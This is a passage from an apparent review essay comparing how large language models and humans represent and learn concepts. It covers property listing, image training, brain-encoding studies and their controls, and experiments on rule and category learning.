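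Chlapanis and colleagues argue that the gap between models and humans is specific to abstract concepts, because the models did better on 119 concrete words. This seems too strong, since the best model score on the concrete words was 0.53 and the human ceiling was at least 0.92. The gap was narrower than for abstract concepts but still large.

The same 21 models did much better at rating 751 nouns on 14 scales, such as how strongly they relate a word to emotion. Claude Sonnet 4.6's ratings correlated most strongly with people's, at 0.76, though it had scored only 0.28 on the first listing task. The paper gives the human ceiling as 0.89 in one place and 0.78 in another, so Claude was either fairly close to the ceiling or very close. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 0.88 on the sensory scales but only 0.12 on the movement scale. Newer models therefore seem to have closed much of the sensory gap that Qihui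 Xu and colleagues found in ratings, but not the gap for action.

Chlapanis and colleagues infer that models have the relevant information but don't use it as people do when they answer freely. They attribute this to training on text prediction, which rewards knowing which words go together. Another possible cause is the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Developers encourage an informative, impersonal style, which could suppress mentions of feelings. Running the same task on models before and after this training would help separate the two explanations.

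### Do images close the gap?

If models differ from people because they lack sensory experience, training them on images should help, at least with things that people see. Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, compared ChatGPT-3.5, which received written descriptions of objects, with Gemini Pro Vision, which received photographs. They collected 4.7 million odd-one-out choices from each model, to match a set of the same size from 12,340 people, who had also seen photographs.

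The researchers then looked for a small number of dimensions that could explain the choices. They gave each object *i* a list *x*ᵢ of 66 weights, none of them negative, and took the similarity of two objects to be the sum of the products of their weights. In this method, the probability that object *k* is the odd one out among *i*, *j* and *k* is

P(k) = exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) / [exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) + exp(xᵢ·xₖ) + exp(xⱼ·xₖ)]

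and an algorithm adjusts the weights until they predict the choices as well as possible. Suppose there are only two dimensions, food and yellowness. A lemon has weights of 1 and 2, a canary 0 and 2, and a strawberry 1 and 0. The similarities are 4 for lemon and canary, 1 for lemon and strawberry, and 0 for canary and strawberry, so the strawberry is the odd one out with a probability of 94%. Without the yellowness dimension, the most likely choice is the canary, at 58%.

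Thirty-one of ChatGPT's 66 dimensions correlated above 0.4 with a human dimension, as did 42 of Gemini's. Both models had dimensions for animals and food. ChatGPT lacked the human dimensions for colour and shape but distinguished more kinds of food. Gemini had some dimensions for shape but none for red or black.

Gemini's choices may have been closer to people's because it had the photographs in front of it when it chose, not because pictures had made its concepts more human. ChatGPT had only general descriptions, which may not mention colour. Du and colleagues report that more detailed descriptions of the images bring the text model's choices closer to people's. The two models also come from different companies. A fairer test gives both models the same text and varies only whether they saw images in training.

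Qihui Xu and colleagues attempted this by comparing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 and Gemini with PaLM. In each pair, only the newer model had trained on images. The newer models improved most on the scales that were most closely related to vision in the human ratings. Across the 18 scales, this relation explained 70% of the variation in improvement for the OpenAI pair and 26% for the Google pair. But the newer models also differed from the older ones in many other ways, and text alone can produce similar gains. In the same study, the text-only model DeepSeek-V3 performed about as well as GPT-4. In *The Grounding Gap*, the correlation on sensory ratings rose from −0.16 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.73 for the 70B version, although neither trained on images.

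Other studies have used more closely matched pairs. *Grounded Concreteness* (Roy, Wang and MacLellan, 2026) compared Llama 3.1 with versions that Meta had extended to handle images, using only text inputs. The table shows its results beside those of Yang and colleagues and of Chlapanis and colleagues.

| Text model and image-trained counterpart | Test | Text only | With image training |
|---|---|---|---|
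| Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | General questions (Roy and colleagues) | 68.0% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | General questions (Roy and colleagues) | 78.8% | 85.5% |
| Qwen2-7B, Qwen2-VL-7B | Sensory questions (Yang and colleagues) | 49.4% | 51.0% |
| Qwen2-72B, Qwen2-VL-72B | Sensory questions (Yang and colleagues) | 62.3% | 63.9% |
| Qwen3 8B, Qwen3-VL 8B | Listing properties, correlation with people (Chlapanis and colleagues) | 0.373 | 0.273 |
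| Qwen3 8B, Qwen3-VL 8B | Rating words, correlation with people (Chlapanis and colleagues) | 0.703 | 0.517 |

Roy and colleagues found that image-trained models had the largest gains on questions with the most concrete words, as one would expect if seeing things helps. But these models also did better on the most abstract questions, so they probably differed from the others in something besides image training. Their ratings of words' concreteness were only slightly closer to people's. The study covers one family of models and didn't control for how common the words are.

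Yang and colleagues found an average gain of just 2.3 percentage points across four pairs, on questions written to test sensory knowledge. They also tested whether a model's vectors place a sensory word closer to its synonym than to its antonym. BERT, which trained only on text, did best, at 72%. In many of the errors, the word was closer to an antonym with similar spelling. For example, "sugarless" was closer to "sugary" than to "unsweetened".

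Sauter, Zuidema and de Heer Kloots (2025) found in *The Curious Case of Visual Grounding* that training with images made the internal representations of words with different meanings easier to tell apart in text-based models, but not in models trained on speech. But there is little sign so far that training with images makes models' sensory concepts much more human-like. Yang and colleagues suggest that pairs of still images and captions teach mainly surface features. Such pairs also contain little information about what it is like to lift or throw something, and models' ratings differ most from people's on action.

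### What answers leave out

A model and a person could reach the same rating for LEMON in different ways. To check how well two open models' answers reflect their internal activity, Du and colleagues compared the similarities implied by each model's odd-one-out choices with the similarities between its activation vectors for the same 48 objects. The correlation was 0.55 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.38 for Qwen2-VL 7B. Qwen's choices also agreed with people's much better than its vectors did (0.70 against 0.42). Those vectors came from the part of Qwen that processes images, and later layers might have matched its answers better. Even so, a model can make human-like choices without a similarly human-like structure in the part that researchers examine.

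A model may represent something it doesn't mention. Chlapanis and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to search two Gemma models for features that track human ratings of sensation, emotion and sociality. For most scales, the best feature correlated with the ratings at 0.6 to 0.8, although picking the best of many candidates inflates these figures. When the researchers held an emotion-related feature at a high value, the smaller model listed 9.4% more internal states. Doing the same with a social feature increased the social properties listed by 14.7%. Some features also responded to words outside their category. A model needs to distinguish words about feelings to predict text, so finding such a feature is compatible with both sides of the grounding debate.

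## Comparing models with brain recordings

Ratings and lists of properties record only what people report. Researchers can get closer to the representations behind those reports by recording people's brain activity while they listen to a story or look at a picture, and comparing it with a model's activations for the same material. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen in voxels, small cubes of brain tissue that each contain many thousands of neurons. It covers the whole brain, but its signal lags neural activity by seconds. Electrocorticography (ECoG) has far more precise timing but requires electrodes on the surface of the brain, usually in people with epilepsy who have had them implanted for medical reasons. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) is also fast and measures neurons' magnetic fields from outside the head, but it locates their source less precisely.

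### How an encoding model works

An encoding model is a regression that predicts brain activity from a language model's activations. Xu and colleagues, whose reverse-dictionary experiments showed that LLaMA3-70B groups objects much as people do, also fitted encoding models to existing fMRI data. Three people had viewed 8,740 photographs of 720 everyday objects over 12 sessions. For each object, Xu and colleagues averaged a voxel's responses to all its photographs to get a single number. They took the model's vector *h* for the same object from a prompt with 24 worked examples, and predicted the voxel's response as

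ŷ = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

where *d* is the length of the vector and the regression chooses the weights *w* and the constant *b*. Suppose one number in the vector is 2 for a dog, 1 for a penguin and 0 for a hammer, and the voxel's responses are 5, 3 and 1. The regression learns to double the number and add 1. If the number for a horse is 1.5, the predicted response to a horse is 4.

The real vectors have thousands of numbers and there are only 720 objects, so many sets of weights would fit the data perfectly, noise included. To limit this, researchers use ridge regression, which minimises Σ(y − ŷ)² + λΣw². The second term penalises large weights, and λ sets how strongly. They also test the regression on data it wasn't fitted to. Xu and colleagues split the objects into 20 groups, fitted the weights on 19 and predicted the responses to the 36 objects in the remaining group. They did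 this for each group in turn and correlated the predicted responses with the real ones.

The predictions were better than chance across much of the visual cortex and beyond it, especially in areas that respond to particular categories, such as faces, bodies or places. The researchers compared regressions with and without the model's vectors to find out what the vectors added to simpler descriptions of the objects. For example, if the model's vectors explain 20% of the variation in a voxel's responses, another set of vectors explains 25%, and the two together explain 30%, then only the model's vectors explain 5 of those percentage points, only the other set explains 10, and either set can explain the remaining 15.

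The model's vectors explained considerably more of the brain activity than FastText's word embeddings did, and the embeddings contributed little of their own. The researchers also used 66 dimensions derived from 4.1 million human odd-one-out choices. These dimensions explained much of the same activity as the model's vectors, particularly in the higher visual areas, but explained more on their own in V1 and V2, where the cortex begins to process what the eyes see. The information missing from the model's vectors was mostly about colour, followed by texture and shape, which fits LLaMA3-70B's mistakes in the odd-one-out test.

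### What a good score shows

The people in this experiment looked at photographs while the model read definitions, and the model's vectors still predicted some activity in V1, which responds to features such as edges and contrast. This is probably because photographs of animals tend to differ from photographs of tools in shape and background, so information about what an object is also helps predict how V1 will respond to it. The result isn't good evidence that LLaMA3 processes edges. The regression needs only some information that the vectors and the brain activity share, even if the model and the brain produced it in different ways or use it for different purposes.

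*Computational Language Modeling and the Promise of In Silico Experimentation* warns against a common mistake, which is to infer that the brain works by predicting the next word because activations from a model trained to do so often predict brain activity well. If a model worked like the brain, its activations should predict brain activity. Failure to predict it is therefore evidence that the model does not work like the brain, provided the recordings are good enough, but success is compatible with many explanations.

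Some of these explanations have nothing to do with meaning. Paris and Finn (2026), in *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*, isolated the part of several models' activations that best predicted people's brain responses to speech. This part predicted the speech's loudness more accurately than an equally small summary of all the activations did, even though the models had received only a transcript. Loudness presumably varies with features of the text, and the regression used those features because the listeners' brains were responding to sound.

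### Controls

The most cited study in the field, by Martin Schrimpf and colleagues (2021), compared 43 models with three sets of brain recordings. In one set, GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, explained all the variation that any model could be expected to explain. Models that were better at predicting the next word also predicted brain activity better, and even untrained models with random weights did surprisingly well. *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the same recordings and found that much of this depended on how Schrimpf's team had split the data.

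Schrimpf's team assigned sentences to the training and test sets at random, so sentences from one passage could be in both. Brain activity changes slowly, partly for reasons unrelated to the text, so a regression can do well on a test sentence by predicting a response similar to those for nearby sentences. Hadidi and colleagues demonstrated this with a baseline that contains no language and gives sentences similar vectors if they are close together in the same passage and unrelated vectors if they come from different passages. With random splits, this baseline roughly matched or outperformed GPT-2 XL at predicting brain activity in all three datasets. When the researchers held out whole passages instead, the baseline's score necessarily fell to zero. GPT-2 XL's score also fell but stayed above zero.

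They then built a second baseline from the position of each word or sentence in the text and the number of words per brain measurement. For one dataset, they added GloVe's fixed word embeddings. GPT-2 XL explained some of the variation in the brain recordings, and the table shows how much of that variation these baselines could also explain.

| Recordings | People | Closeness in time (random splits) | Position and word rate (whole passages, sentences or stories held out) |
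|---|---|---|---|
| fMRI, reading passages | 10 | over 80% | over 85%, with GloVe |
| ECoG, reading sentences | 5 | over 50% | over 80% |
| fMRI, listening to stories | 5 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

In every dataset, position and word rate accounted for over 98% of an untrained GPT-2 XL's success at predicting brain recordings. This is a simpler explanation for the success of untrained models, which some researchers had taken as a sign that the transformer design is itself brain-like. The link between how well a model predicts the next word and how well it predicts brain recordings also disappeared in tests that held out whole passages and compared only models that use context.

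These results don't discredit the whole field. The datasets are small (one has just 52 sentences), and Hadidi and colleagues reviewed 28 studies of other recordings and found that only one used random splits. Studies with longer stories often find that models that are better at predicting the next word are also better at predicting brain activity. Word position is also an ambiguous control, because in the ECoG data, activity at many electrodes builds up over a sentence as the reader puts its meaning together. A baseline that includes word position may therefore partly track comprehension.

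Xu and colleagues' brain results largely avoid these problems. Their participants saw pictures, so word rate and position in a passage were not factors. No object appeared in both the training and the test data.

### Layers and timing

*Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain* (Goldstein, Ham and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the order of a language model's layers matches the order in which the brain processes a word over time. Nine people with epilepsy listened to a 30-minute podcast of about 5,000 words while electrodes recorded their brain activity. For every electrode and every layer of GPT-2 XL, the researchers fitted separate regressions at 161 moments, from two seconds before the start of each word to two seconds after it, to find when each layer best predicted the activity.

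In the inferior frontal gyrus, which includes Broca's area, the middle layers gave the best predictions overall, but the early layers' predictions peaked sooner than the late layers'. For words that GPT-2 XL had predicted correctly, the correlation between a layer's depth and the time of its peak was 0.85. It was above 0.9 in two other language areas, the anterior superior temporal gyrus and the temporal pole. In the temporal pole, the first layer's predictions peaked about 100 milliseconds before the word began, and the last layer's peaked about 400 milliseconds after it began. An area close to the auditory cortex showed no clear order. Llama 2, a newer model with 32 layers, gave similar results. Traditional linguistic descriptions (speech sounds, word parts, grammar and meaning) also predicted some brain activity, but their peaks didn't follow the expected order.

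This order is more relevant than a single overall score to whether models and people use the same steps, but it could have a simpler cause. A model's early layers may mostly represent the word it has just read, and its late layers the word it expects next. A listener hears those words one after the other, roughly 360 milliseconds apart in this podcast, so the early layers would match earlier brain activity even if the brain had no comparable stages. To test this, Goldstein and colleagues made artificial layers by blending the first and last layers in different proportions. The real layers showed a significantly stronger order than the blends. This rules out a smooth shift from one word to the next as the explanation, but a more uneven shift could still explain the result.

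The correlations of 0.85 and above are also less certain than they look. Each layer changes the residual stream only slightly, so neighbouring layers are very similar and 48 layers provide far fewer than 48 independent observations. Only seven of the nine patients had electrodes in the areas of interest, and the temporal pole had six electrodes in total. However, depth did predict timing in a separate analysis that allowed for differences between electrodes and patients.

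Even if the order is real, GPT-2 XL and the brain produce it through different mechanisms. GPT-2 XL uses different weights at each layer, while the brain showed the sequence over time within one small area. Goldstein and colleagues suggest that a recurrent network, which applies the same weights repeatedly, might be a better model of such an area.

### How much of a model matches the brain

Paris and Finn measured how much of a language model's activations an encoding model needs to predict brain activity. They used what appear to be the same podcast recordings, electrode recordings of people watching the film *Cars 2*, and fMRI of people listening to stories. After fitting a ridge regression, they found the few directions in the activations that contributed most to its predictions. They then refitted the regression on these directions alone, adding more until the predictions stopped improving.

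Between 1% and 3% of the dimensions were enough to recover the full score. For GPT-2 XL, whose vectors have 1,600 numbers, that would be 16 to 48 directions, each a weighted mixture of all 1,600 numbers. The same directions worked nearly as well for people whose recordings the researchers hadn't used to choose the directions, and partly carried over from one dataset to another. When the researchers instead kept the directions along which the activations vary most, they generally needed hundreds.

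This result has two possible explanations, which the study can't separate. Paris and Finn note that brain recordings are coarse and may contain only a few dozen signals that any model could predict. Alternatively, the recordings may contain more than that, and the models' activations may lack it. The result therefore doesn't show that models are 1 to 3% human-like. An untrained GPT-2 was among the networks that needed so few dimensions, which suggests that the small number reflects the recordings or the material at least as much as anything the models have learned.

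The result does show that we can infer little about the rest of a model from its encoding score. A regression can ignore almost everything in the activations, so a model can score highly even if the main differences between its representations are unlike the main differences between brain responses.

### Who did what to whom

Representational similarity analysis doesn't have this freedom, because it compares distances that depend on the whole vector. Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2026) used it in *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations*, with sentences designed to separate the meanings of words from the way they are combined. For example, two sentences have the same words, but in one a cameraman brings equipment to a director, and in the other a director brings the cameraman to the equipment. Thirty people read 108 such sentences in a powerful fMRI scanner.

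For each pair of sentences, the researchers measured how similar the brain responses were and compared this with the similarity from four kinds of model. The first averages the word vectors, so it ignores word order. The second is a group of five transformers, whose results the researchers averaged. The third has a separate vector for each role, such as the one who acts or the thing acted on, and the fourth represents a sentence as a graph of its relations. Across all pairs, every model correlated positively with the brain, and the transformers did no better than the word average. The two sentences in most pairs have different words, so they are easy to tell apart.

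On the 918 pairs that share many words, the correlation was −0.204 for the word average, −0.045 for the transformers, 0.070 for the model with roles and 0.047 for the graphs. The transformers did clearly better than the word average, which ignores word order, but they still represented sentences with swapped roles as too similar. Fodor and colleagues conclude that transformers' representations of sentence meaning match the brain's poorly.

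The transformers' failure to match the brain recordings is only weak evidence that their grasp of meaning is unlike ours. All the correlations are small, and people's own ratings of how similar the sentences are had a correlation of about zero with the recordings. Pairs of long sentences also produced similar brain activity whatever they meant, though the main results held up when the researchers allowed for sentence length. The model with roles relies on GPT-4 to label who did what, so at least one transformer can extract this information when asked, even though it has little influence on the distances between transformers' sentence vectors.

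An earlier encoding study, *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity*, also found that models predict brain responses mainly from word meanings rather than grammar. But it used the passage-reading recordings that Hadidi and colleagues reanalysed. In those recordings, position and word rate account for about 55% of what GloVe's word vectors explain and over 80% of what a measure of grammar explains, so the recordings are a poor basis for judging whether word meaning or grammar matters more. The carefully matched sentences of Fodor and colleagues provide better evidence.

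### Social and emotional meaning

Large language models may match the brain better on some aspects of meaning than on others. Hong, Shao and Feng (2026), in *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, examined this by using MEG to record one Mandarin speaker telling eight stories, then recording 22 listeners as they heard them. When a listener follows a story, their brain activity partly tracks the speaker's. The researchers asked which aspects of meaning explain this link beyond what the sound of the speech explains.

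Twenty people and five models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, rated 766 words from the stories on ten dimensions, including perception, movement, time, emotion and causality. The models' ratings explained the link between speaker and listener about as well overall as the human ratings did. But the contributions of individual dimensions differed between the models' and human ratings, most for animacy, emotion and socialness. Larger models were closer to people but still differed from them.

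An overall score would have missed these differences. Hong and colleagues used only the models' ratings, not their activations, so the study doesn't show how the models organise meaning internally. The words were also rated out of context, even though emotion and social meaning depend heavily on who is speaking to whom.

*Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* reached a similar result from actual activations. The researchers looked for common themes in the passages where a language model predicted brain responses badly, and the main ones were social and emotional intelligence and physical common sense. Training GPT-2 XL further on material about these themes improved its predictions of brain activity. Both studies used stories, in which feelings and relationships matter a great deal, so the same gaps might be less visible in other kinds of text.

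### Brain similarity during training

A team from EPFL in Switzerland, MIT and Georgia Tech measured how similar eight models of different sizes were to the brain's language network, a set of areas that specialise in language, at 34 points during training on 300 billion tokens. The similarity rose early and then levelled off, while the models' abilities continued to improve. If models became more like people as they learned more, the similarity should have kept growing. It followed the models' formal competence (knowledge of the rules and patterns of a language) more closely than their functional competence (using language to understand and act in the world).

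*Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) found a related pattern in OLMo-2 7B, a model whose developers released copies from many stages of training. As the model learned grammar, it began to predict activity in one hemisphere of the brain better than in the other. In 2022, Caucheteux and King concluded that a model's similarity to the brain depends mainly on how well it predicts words from context, but Hadidi and colleagues point out that even in that study's data, similarity and prediction could diverge later in training.

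The levelling off is evidence against the idea that better prediction makes a model steadily more brain-like. It doesn't show that a model's concepts stop becoming more human-like at that point. People also use areas outside the language network to reason and solve problems, and a model could become more similar to those areas while its match with the language network stays flat. The link with grammar is only a correlation over time. Models also learn much about the meanings of common words early in training, and that could equally have produced the rise.

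Directly changing a model's similarity to the brain is a stronger test. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) trained models to lose the information that predicts brain activity while trying to keep their ability to model language. These models did worse on tests of linguistic knowledge than comparison models that had kept their similarity to the brain, and in many cases training for more similarity improved performance. So the information that models share with the brain is useful to the models. But models and brains could still use different mechanisms, since much of what helps predict a listener's brain activity is information about language, and any system that lost it would probably get worse at language.

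## How models and people learn new concepts

Studies of learning examine how people and models acquire new concepts, whereas comparisons of judgments and brain recordings mostly concern concepts they already have.

A language model can learn in three ways. Pretraining is the initial training on next-token prediction. It is usually compared to childhood, although pretraining also has to supply whatever evolution has built into a child's brain. Further training adjusts the weights of a pretrained model on new text. Engineers often call it fine-tuning, or continual pretraining if the new dataset is large and general. It is most like an adult learning something and storing it in long-term memory. In-context learning uses examples in the prompt to handle a new case. The model's weights stay the same, so what it has learned is lost when the examples are removed. Researchers have compared this with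 working memory, which holds what a person is thinking about, and with episodic memory, which can store an event after one experience.

### Pretraining

Shani and colleagues traced how categories develop in OLMo-7B, an open model. They took 57 copies saved during pretraining, from about 4 billion tokens to 2.5 trillion, and measured how well the groups in each copy's vectors matched human categories. The match started near zero, reached 80% of its final level within the first 10% of training, and then rose slowly. During the slow rise, the layer that best matched human categories moved from layer 29 to layer 23. Several other measures, such as how narrowly the model focuses its attention, also changed quickly at first and then slowly. Shani and colleagues conclude that the model first forms concepts and then reorganises them into a more efficient code.

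The quick start is weak evidence for a separate phase of concept formation, because models improve fastest early in training on many measures, including next-token prediction. The move to layer 23 could also simply reflect the last layers increasingly specialising in choosing the next token, which would leave information about categories clearest a little earlier in the model. The analysis covers one model and one training run.

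The first 10% of OLMo-7B's training contains about 250 billion tokens. Someone who heard 30,000 words a day for 80 years would hear fewer than 900 million words. OLMo-7B therefore learned categories quickly only relative to the length of its training. Shani and colleagues compared the model's categories with those of adults, so their results don't show whether it acquires categories in the same order as children. Testing that would require data on how children group things at several ages.

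### Learning invented concepts by further training

Researchers can control further training much more closely. In *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) collected facts about 500 concrete concepts, such as DOG, and 500 abstract ones, such as LOVE, from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge. They replaced the concepts' names with invented words, then trained GPT-2 Large and three newer models on sentences stating these facts, for example that the thing with the invented name can run. The test sentences used different wording, so memorising the training sentences was not enough to do well on the test.

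The researchers measured learning with the logit, the raw score that a model gives a possible next token before it converts the scores into probabilities. If s₀ is the average score of the correct answers for a concept before training, s₁ the score after training on the invented concepts, and s₂ the score after yet more training on biographies of made-up people, then

learning = s₁ − s₀

forgetting = s₁ − s₂

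A concept whose score rises from 4 to 14 and then falls to 9 has a learning value of 10 and a forgetting value of 5.

The researchers also looked for which parts of the model handle each concept. A model's attention heads and feed-forward blocks pass signals to one another, and some of these connections matter more than others for a given answer. They used an algorithm to estimate how important every connection is for all the facts about one concept, then kept just enough of the most important connections to preserve at least 70% of the full model's performance on the concept. These connections form the concept's circuit, and four standard measures describe its shape. Density is the share of possible connections that are present, so a circuit with 9 of 45 possible connections has a density of 0.2. The other three measure how far a few hubs dominate the circuit, how short its paths are, and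 how deep its most tightly connected core is.

In GPT-2 Large, concepts with denser circuits had larger gains during learning (a rank correlation of 0.45) and larger losses afterwards (0.46). In the three newer models, the correlations were 0.33 to 0.40 for learning and 0.39 to 0.42 for forgetting. Random circuits showed almost no relation. While a model learned, its circuits grew denser for about five passes through the data and then settled. When the model moved on to the biographies, the circuits grew even denser at first and then gradually thinned out.

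Yao and colleagues infer a trade-off in which a model forgets most about the concepts it learned best. Part of this trade-off comes from the arithmetic, because a higher peak score (s₁) increases both measured learning and measured forgetting. Suppose the scores for two concepts both start at 4 and end at 9, but one peaks at 14 and the other at 11. The first concept counts as both better learned (a gain of 10 against 7) and more forgotten (a loss of 5 against 2).

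The results on interference are more convincing. Yao and colleagues trained models on each concept together with 100 others, which were either the most similar to it, moderately similar or the least similar. GPT-2 Large gave the correct answers an average probability of 57.5% after training with the most similar concepts, 67.2% with moderately similar ones and 75.9% with the least similar. The three newer models showed the same order, with smaller gaps. The effect remained when the concepts' facts had no words in common. The circuits of similar concepts also shared more connections, which suggests that the concepts interfere because they use the same parts of the model. People also confuse similar memories, so this is a similarity, though the researchers didn't test people.

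Some kinds of knowledge help a model learn others. Training on the properties and uses of things made it easier to learn which category they belong to, while the reverse order helped much less. The largest improvement the paper highlights is 64%, for learning synonyms and antonyms after training on broader and narrower categories. That number is hard to interpret because it is a percentage of a logit. Adding 10 to every logit would change the percentage but leave the probabilities the same, so only the direction of the effect is informative.

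A further experiment, with recent real-world facts, shows how fragile such learning can be. After GPT-2 Large had learned the facts and then trained on the biographies, it correctly answered only 1.9% of questions about the facts. When the researchers mixed in the training text for a random tenth of the earlier concepts, it answered 60.9% correctly. Choosing the concepts with the densest circuits instead of at random raised this to 69.2%. An adult who learned some news and then read a stack of biographies would forget part of the news, but would be unlikely to forget almost all of it.

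The task may also have been easier than learning new concepts, because the models could have learned some of the invented words as new names for concepts they already had. For example, a word for something that runs, has four legs and can have fleas describes a dog, which the models already knew about.

### People and models on the same task

Han and McClelland (2025), in *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't*, gave people and models the same sentences, from which both had to learn an invented ranking of five famous Americans by chess skill. If the ranking is Lincoln, Einstein, Kennedy, Presley, Roosevelt, a learner sees statements about only neighbours in the ranking, such as "Lincoln is better than Einstein", and answers true or false. Each pair always appears in the same order. The test then includes reversed statements, such as "Einstein is worse than Lincoln",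 and statements about people further apart in the ranking, such as Lincoln and Presley.

Of 72 people, 54 learned the original statements well enough to continue. Three models with about 70 billion weights each learned them perfectly through fine-tuning. On the whole test, people averaged 90% when the ranking put Einstein above Presley, the expected order, and 86% when it put Presley above Einstein. The fine-tuned models averaged 79% and 73%. The models remembered the original statements but scored at chance on the reversed ones. Earlier research had found the same failure, known as the reversal curse, in models trained on statements of the form "A is B".

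The failure makes sense because training makes "True" more probable after a sentence that begins with Lincoln, but nothing in the procedure requires the same change after a sentence that begins with Einstein. A person who understands "better than" can infer the reversed statement without being taught it separately.

In a questionnaire afterwards, 37 of the 54 people reported that they had the full ranking in mind during the test, although they hadn't been asked to. They scored about 10 percentage points higher than the others. They also took roughly the same time on every kind of question, while the others took longer when they had to combine or reverse statements. The 37 seem to have turned the separate statements into a single ordered list and read the answers off it.

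The same models did better when the researchers put all the statements in the prompt instead of training on them, but they still did worse than people. The models were also less likely than people to judge that Presley was the better player. When Llama 3.1 70B was given the ranking as a list, it answered almost perfectly. So it could use a ranked list but hadn't made one from the statements, even when the researchers let it reason in writing before answering.

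The comparison slightly favours people, because the researchers dropped participants who failed to learn the statements. The models are from 2023 and 2024, and newer models that produce long chains of reasoning might well write out the ranking if the statements were in the prompt. That would improve learning from the prompt, but it wouldn't show that training the weights on one-way statements produces knowledge that works in both directions.

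### Finding a rule from examples

In 2000, the psychologist Jacob Feldman showed that how hard a rule is for people to learn depends largely on the length of its shortest logical description. For example, "blue" is easier to learn than "blue or small, but not both". A common explanation is that people favour the simplest rule that fits what they have seen.

Wang (2025), in *Complexity of In-Context Concept Learning in Language Models*, tested whether in-context learning has the same bias. Each prompt introduces the made-up word "bnik" and gives labelled examples. For instance, Bob has 7 out of 99 trees, the question is whether he has "bnik of the trees", and the answer is yes. In one example prompt, the first nine cases are:

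- yes for 7 of 99, 9 of 72, 3 of 56 and 12 of 84
- no for 13 of 17, 36 of 40, 47 of 82, 70 of 100 and 37 of 56

The simplest rule that fits so far is "fewer than 13", or x < 13, where *x* is the number someone has. This rule has one operator. The tenth case is 32 of 69, and the answer is yes. Because 13 of 17 was a no, no single cut-off on *x* can now work, and a learner has to consider the share instead. The highest share with a yes is 32 of 69 (46%), and the lowest with a no is 47 of 82 (57%), so "less than half" fits all ten cases. With *n* as the total, this is x < ½ · n, which has two operators, a comparison and a multiplication.

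The prompt then has a question about 3 of 99 apples. The answer is yes under both rules, so a model could answer correctly without having learned "bnik". Wang therefore used 1,000 questions for each concept, and the answer to half of them was yes.

He compared concepts that need from one to five operators, with 18 concepts at each level, and gave the models ten positive and ten negative examples each time. As the number of operators rose from one to five, the accuracy of Qwen2-72B fell from 90% to 74% and that of Gemma 2 9B from 83% to 66%. Across four models, the correlation between the number of operators and average accuracy ranged from −0.85 to −0.96. Each correlation is based on only five averages, and one was not statistically significant. Longer rules also involve more arithmetic, which could lower accuracy even if a model had found the right rule.

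Wang tested no people, so the comparison with people relies on earlier findings about other rules. Wang also found a second parallel in another model, K2-65B, which learned the rule "more than a given share" better than "less than a given share". People are also slower and less accurate with "less than". Both rules have two operators, so their length can't explain the difference.

### Do models follow human learning curves?

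Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, compared models with people example by example. They used an existing experiment in which people saw small sets of shapes, had to work out which shapes were "wudsy", and were then shown the right answers for each set. Of the 112 rules for what counted as wudsy, 34 depend only on the object itself, as in "circle or blue". The other 78 include rules about the rest of the set, as in "the only blue object". The models received the shapes as text, such as "medium blue rectangle", along with the answers for all the earlier sets.

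The table gives accuracy on the last quarter of the objects, when learners had seen most of the examples.

| Learner | Rules about single objects | Rules that can involve the whole set |
|---|---|---|
| People | 93.2% | 79.2% |
| GPT-4 | 98.7% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 7B | 96.9% | 78.4% |

The scores in the second column are weaker evidence than they seem. GPT-2, a much weaker model, scored 70.9% on a shorter version of the task, on which people scored 75.3%. A learner can probably do quite well on these rules by guessing the more common answer.

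The researchers then asked GPT-4 to state its rule before it answered. Its answers matched the stated rule about 96% of the time, so the stated rules are a reasonable guide to how it chose its answers. Its final rule was equivalent to the right one in 44% of cases when the rule was about single objects, and in none of the other cases. When the rule was "the only blue object", for example, GPT-4 gave "small blue rectangle or triangle". It tended to string together the features of earlier wudsy objects, which is closer to remembering examples than to finding a rule. People might do this too, but the original experimenters found people's descriptions of their rules too vague to analyse.

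The best existing account of human performance on this task is a Bayesian model. It searches for combinations of built-in logical operators, such as "and", "not" and "every", that fit the examples, favoring short combinations. Loo and colleagues tested whether Gemma 7B could predict people's answers better. Because the Bayesian model has settings fitted to human data, they also trained Gemma on people's answers to one collection of examples and tested it on another. After this training, Gemma's predictions explained 84.8% of the variation in people's answers, more than the Bayesian model's did. Gemma's accuracy often dipped at the same examples as people's, typically those that rule out the best guess so far, as the example 32 of 69 does for "bnik".

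As with Centaur, Gemma's close match to people's answers is less impressive because it was trained on people's answers. This training changed about 2% of Gemma's weights, which is still over a hundred million numbers. Training Gemma on the correct answers instead made it more accurate, but it then explained only 57.6% of the variation in people's answers, so its human-like mistakes came largely from the human data.

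When the researchers left 20 rules out of the training, Gemma predicted people's answers to those rules about as well as before, so it had not just memorised how people respond to each rule. But the training made almost no difference on two rules about which shape has the majority or minority colour, a notion that none of the other rules used. Gemma also failed completely on a few rules that people learn, such as "same colour as another object". The study is good evidence that a language model can reproduce human learning curves without built-in logic, but weaker evidence that in-context learning alone produces them.

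These experiments may also not involve new concepts at all. A model has already met the concept LESS THAN HALF many times, so the task may only be to recognise it under a new name. The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised the same problem about people. He argued that if we learn a concept by guessing what it is and checking the guess, we must already be able to think it.

### Do similar items move apart?

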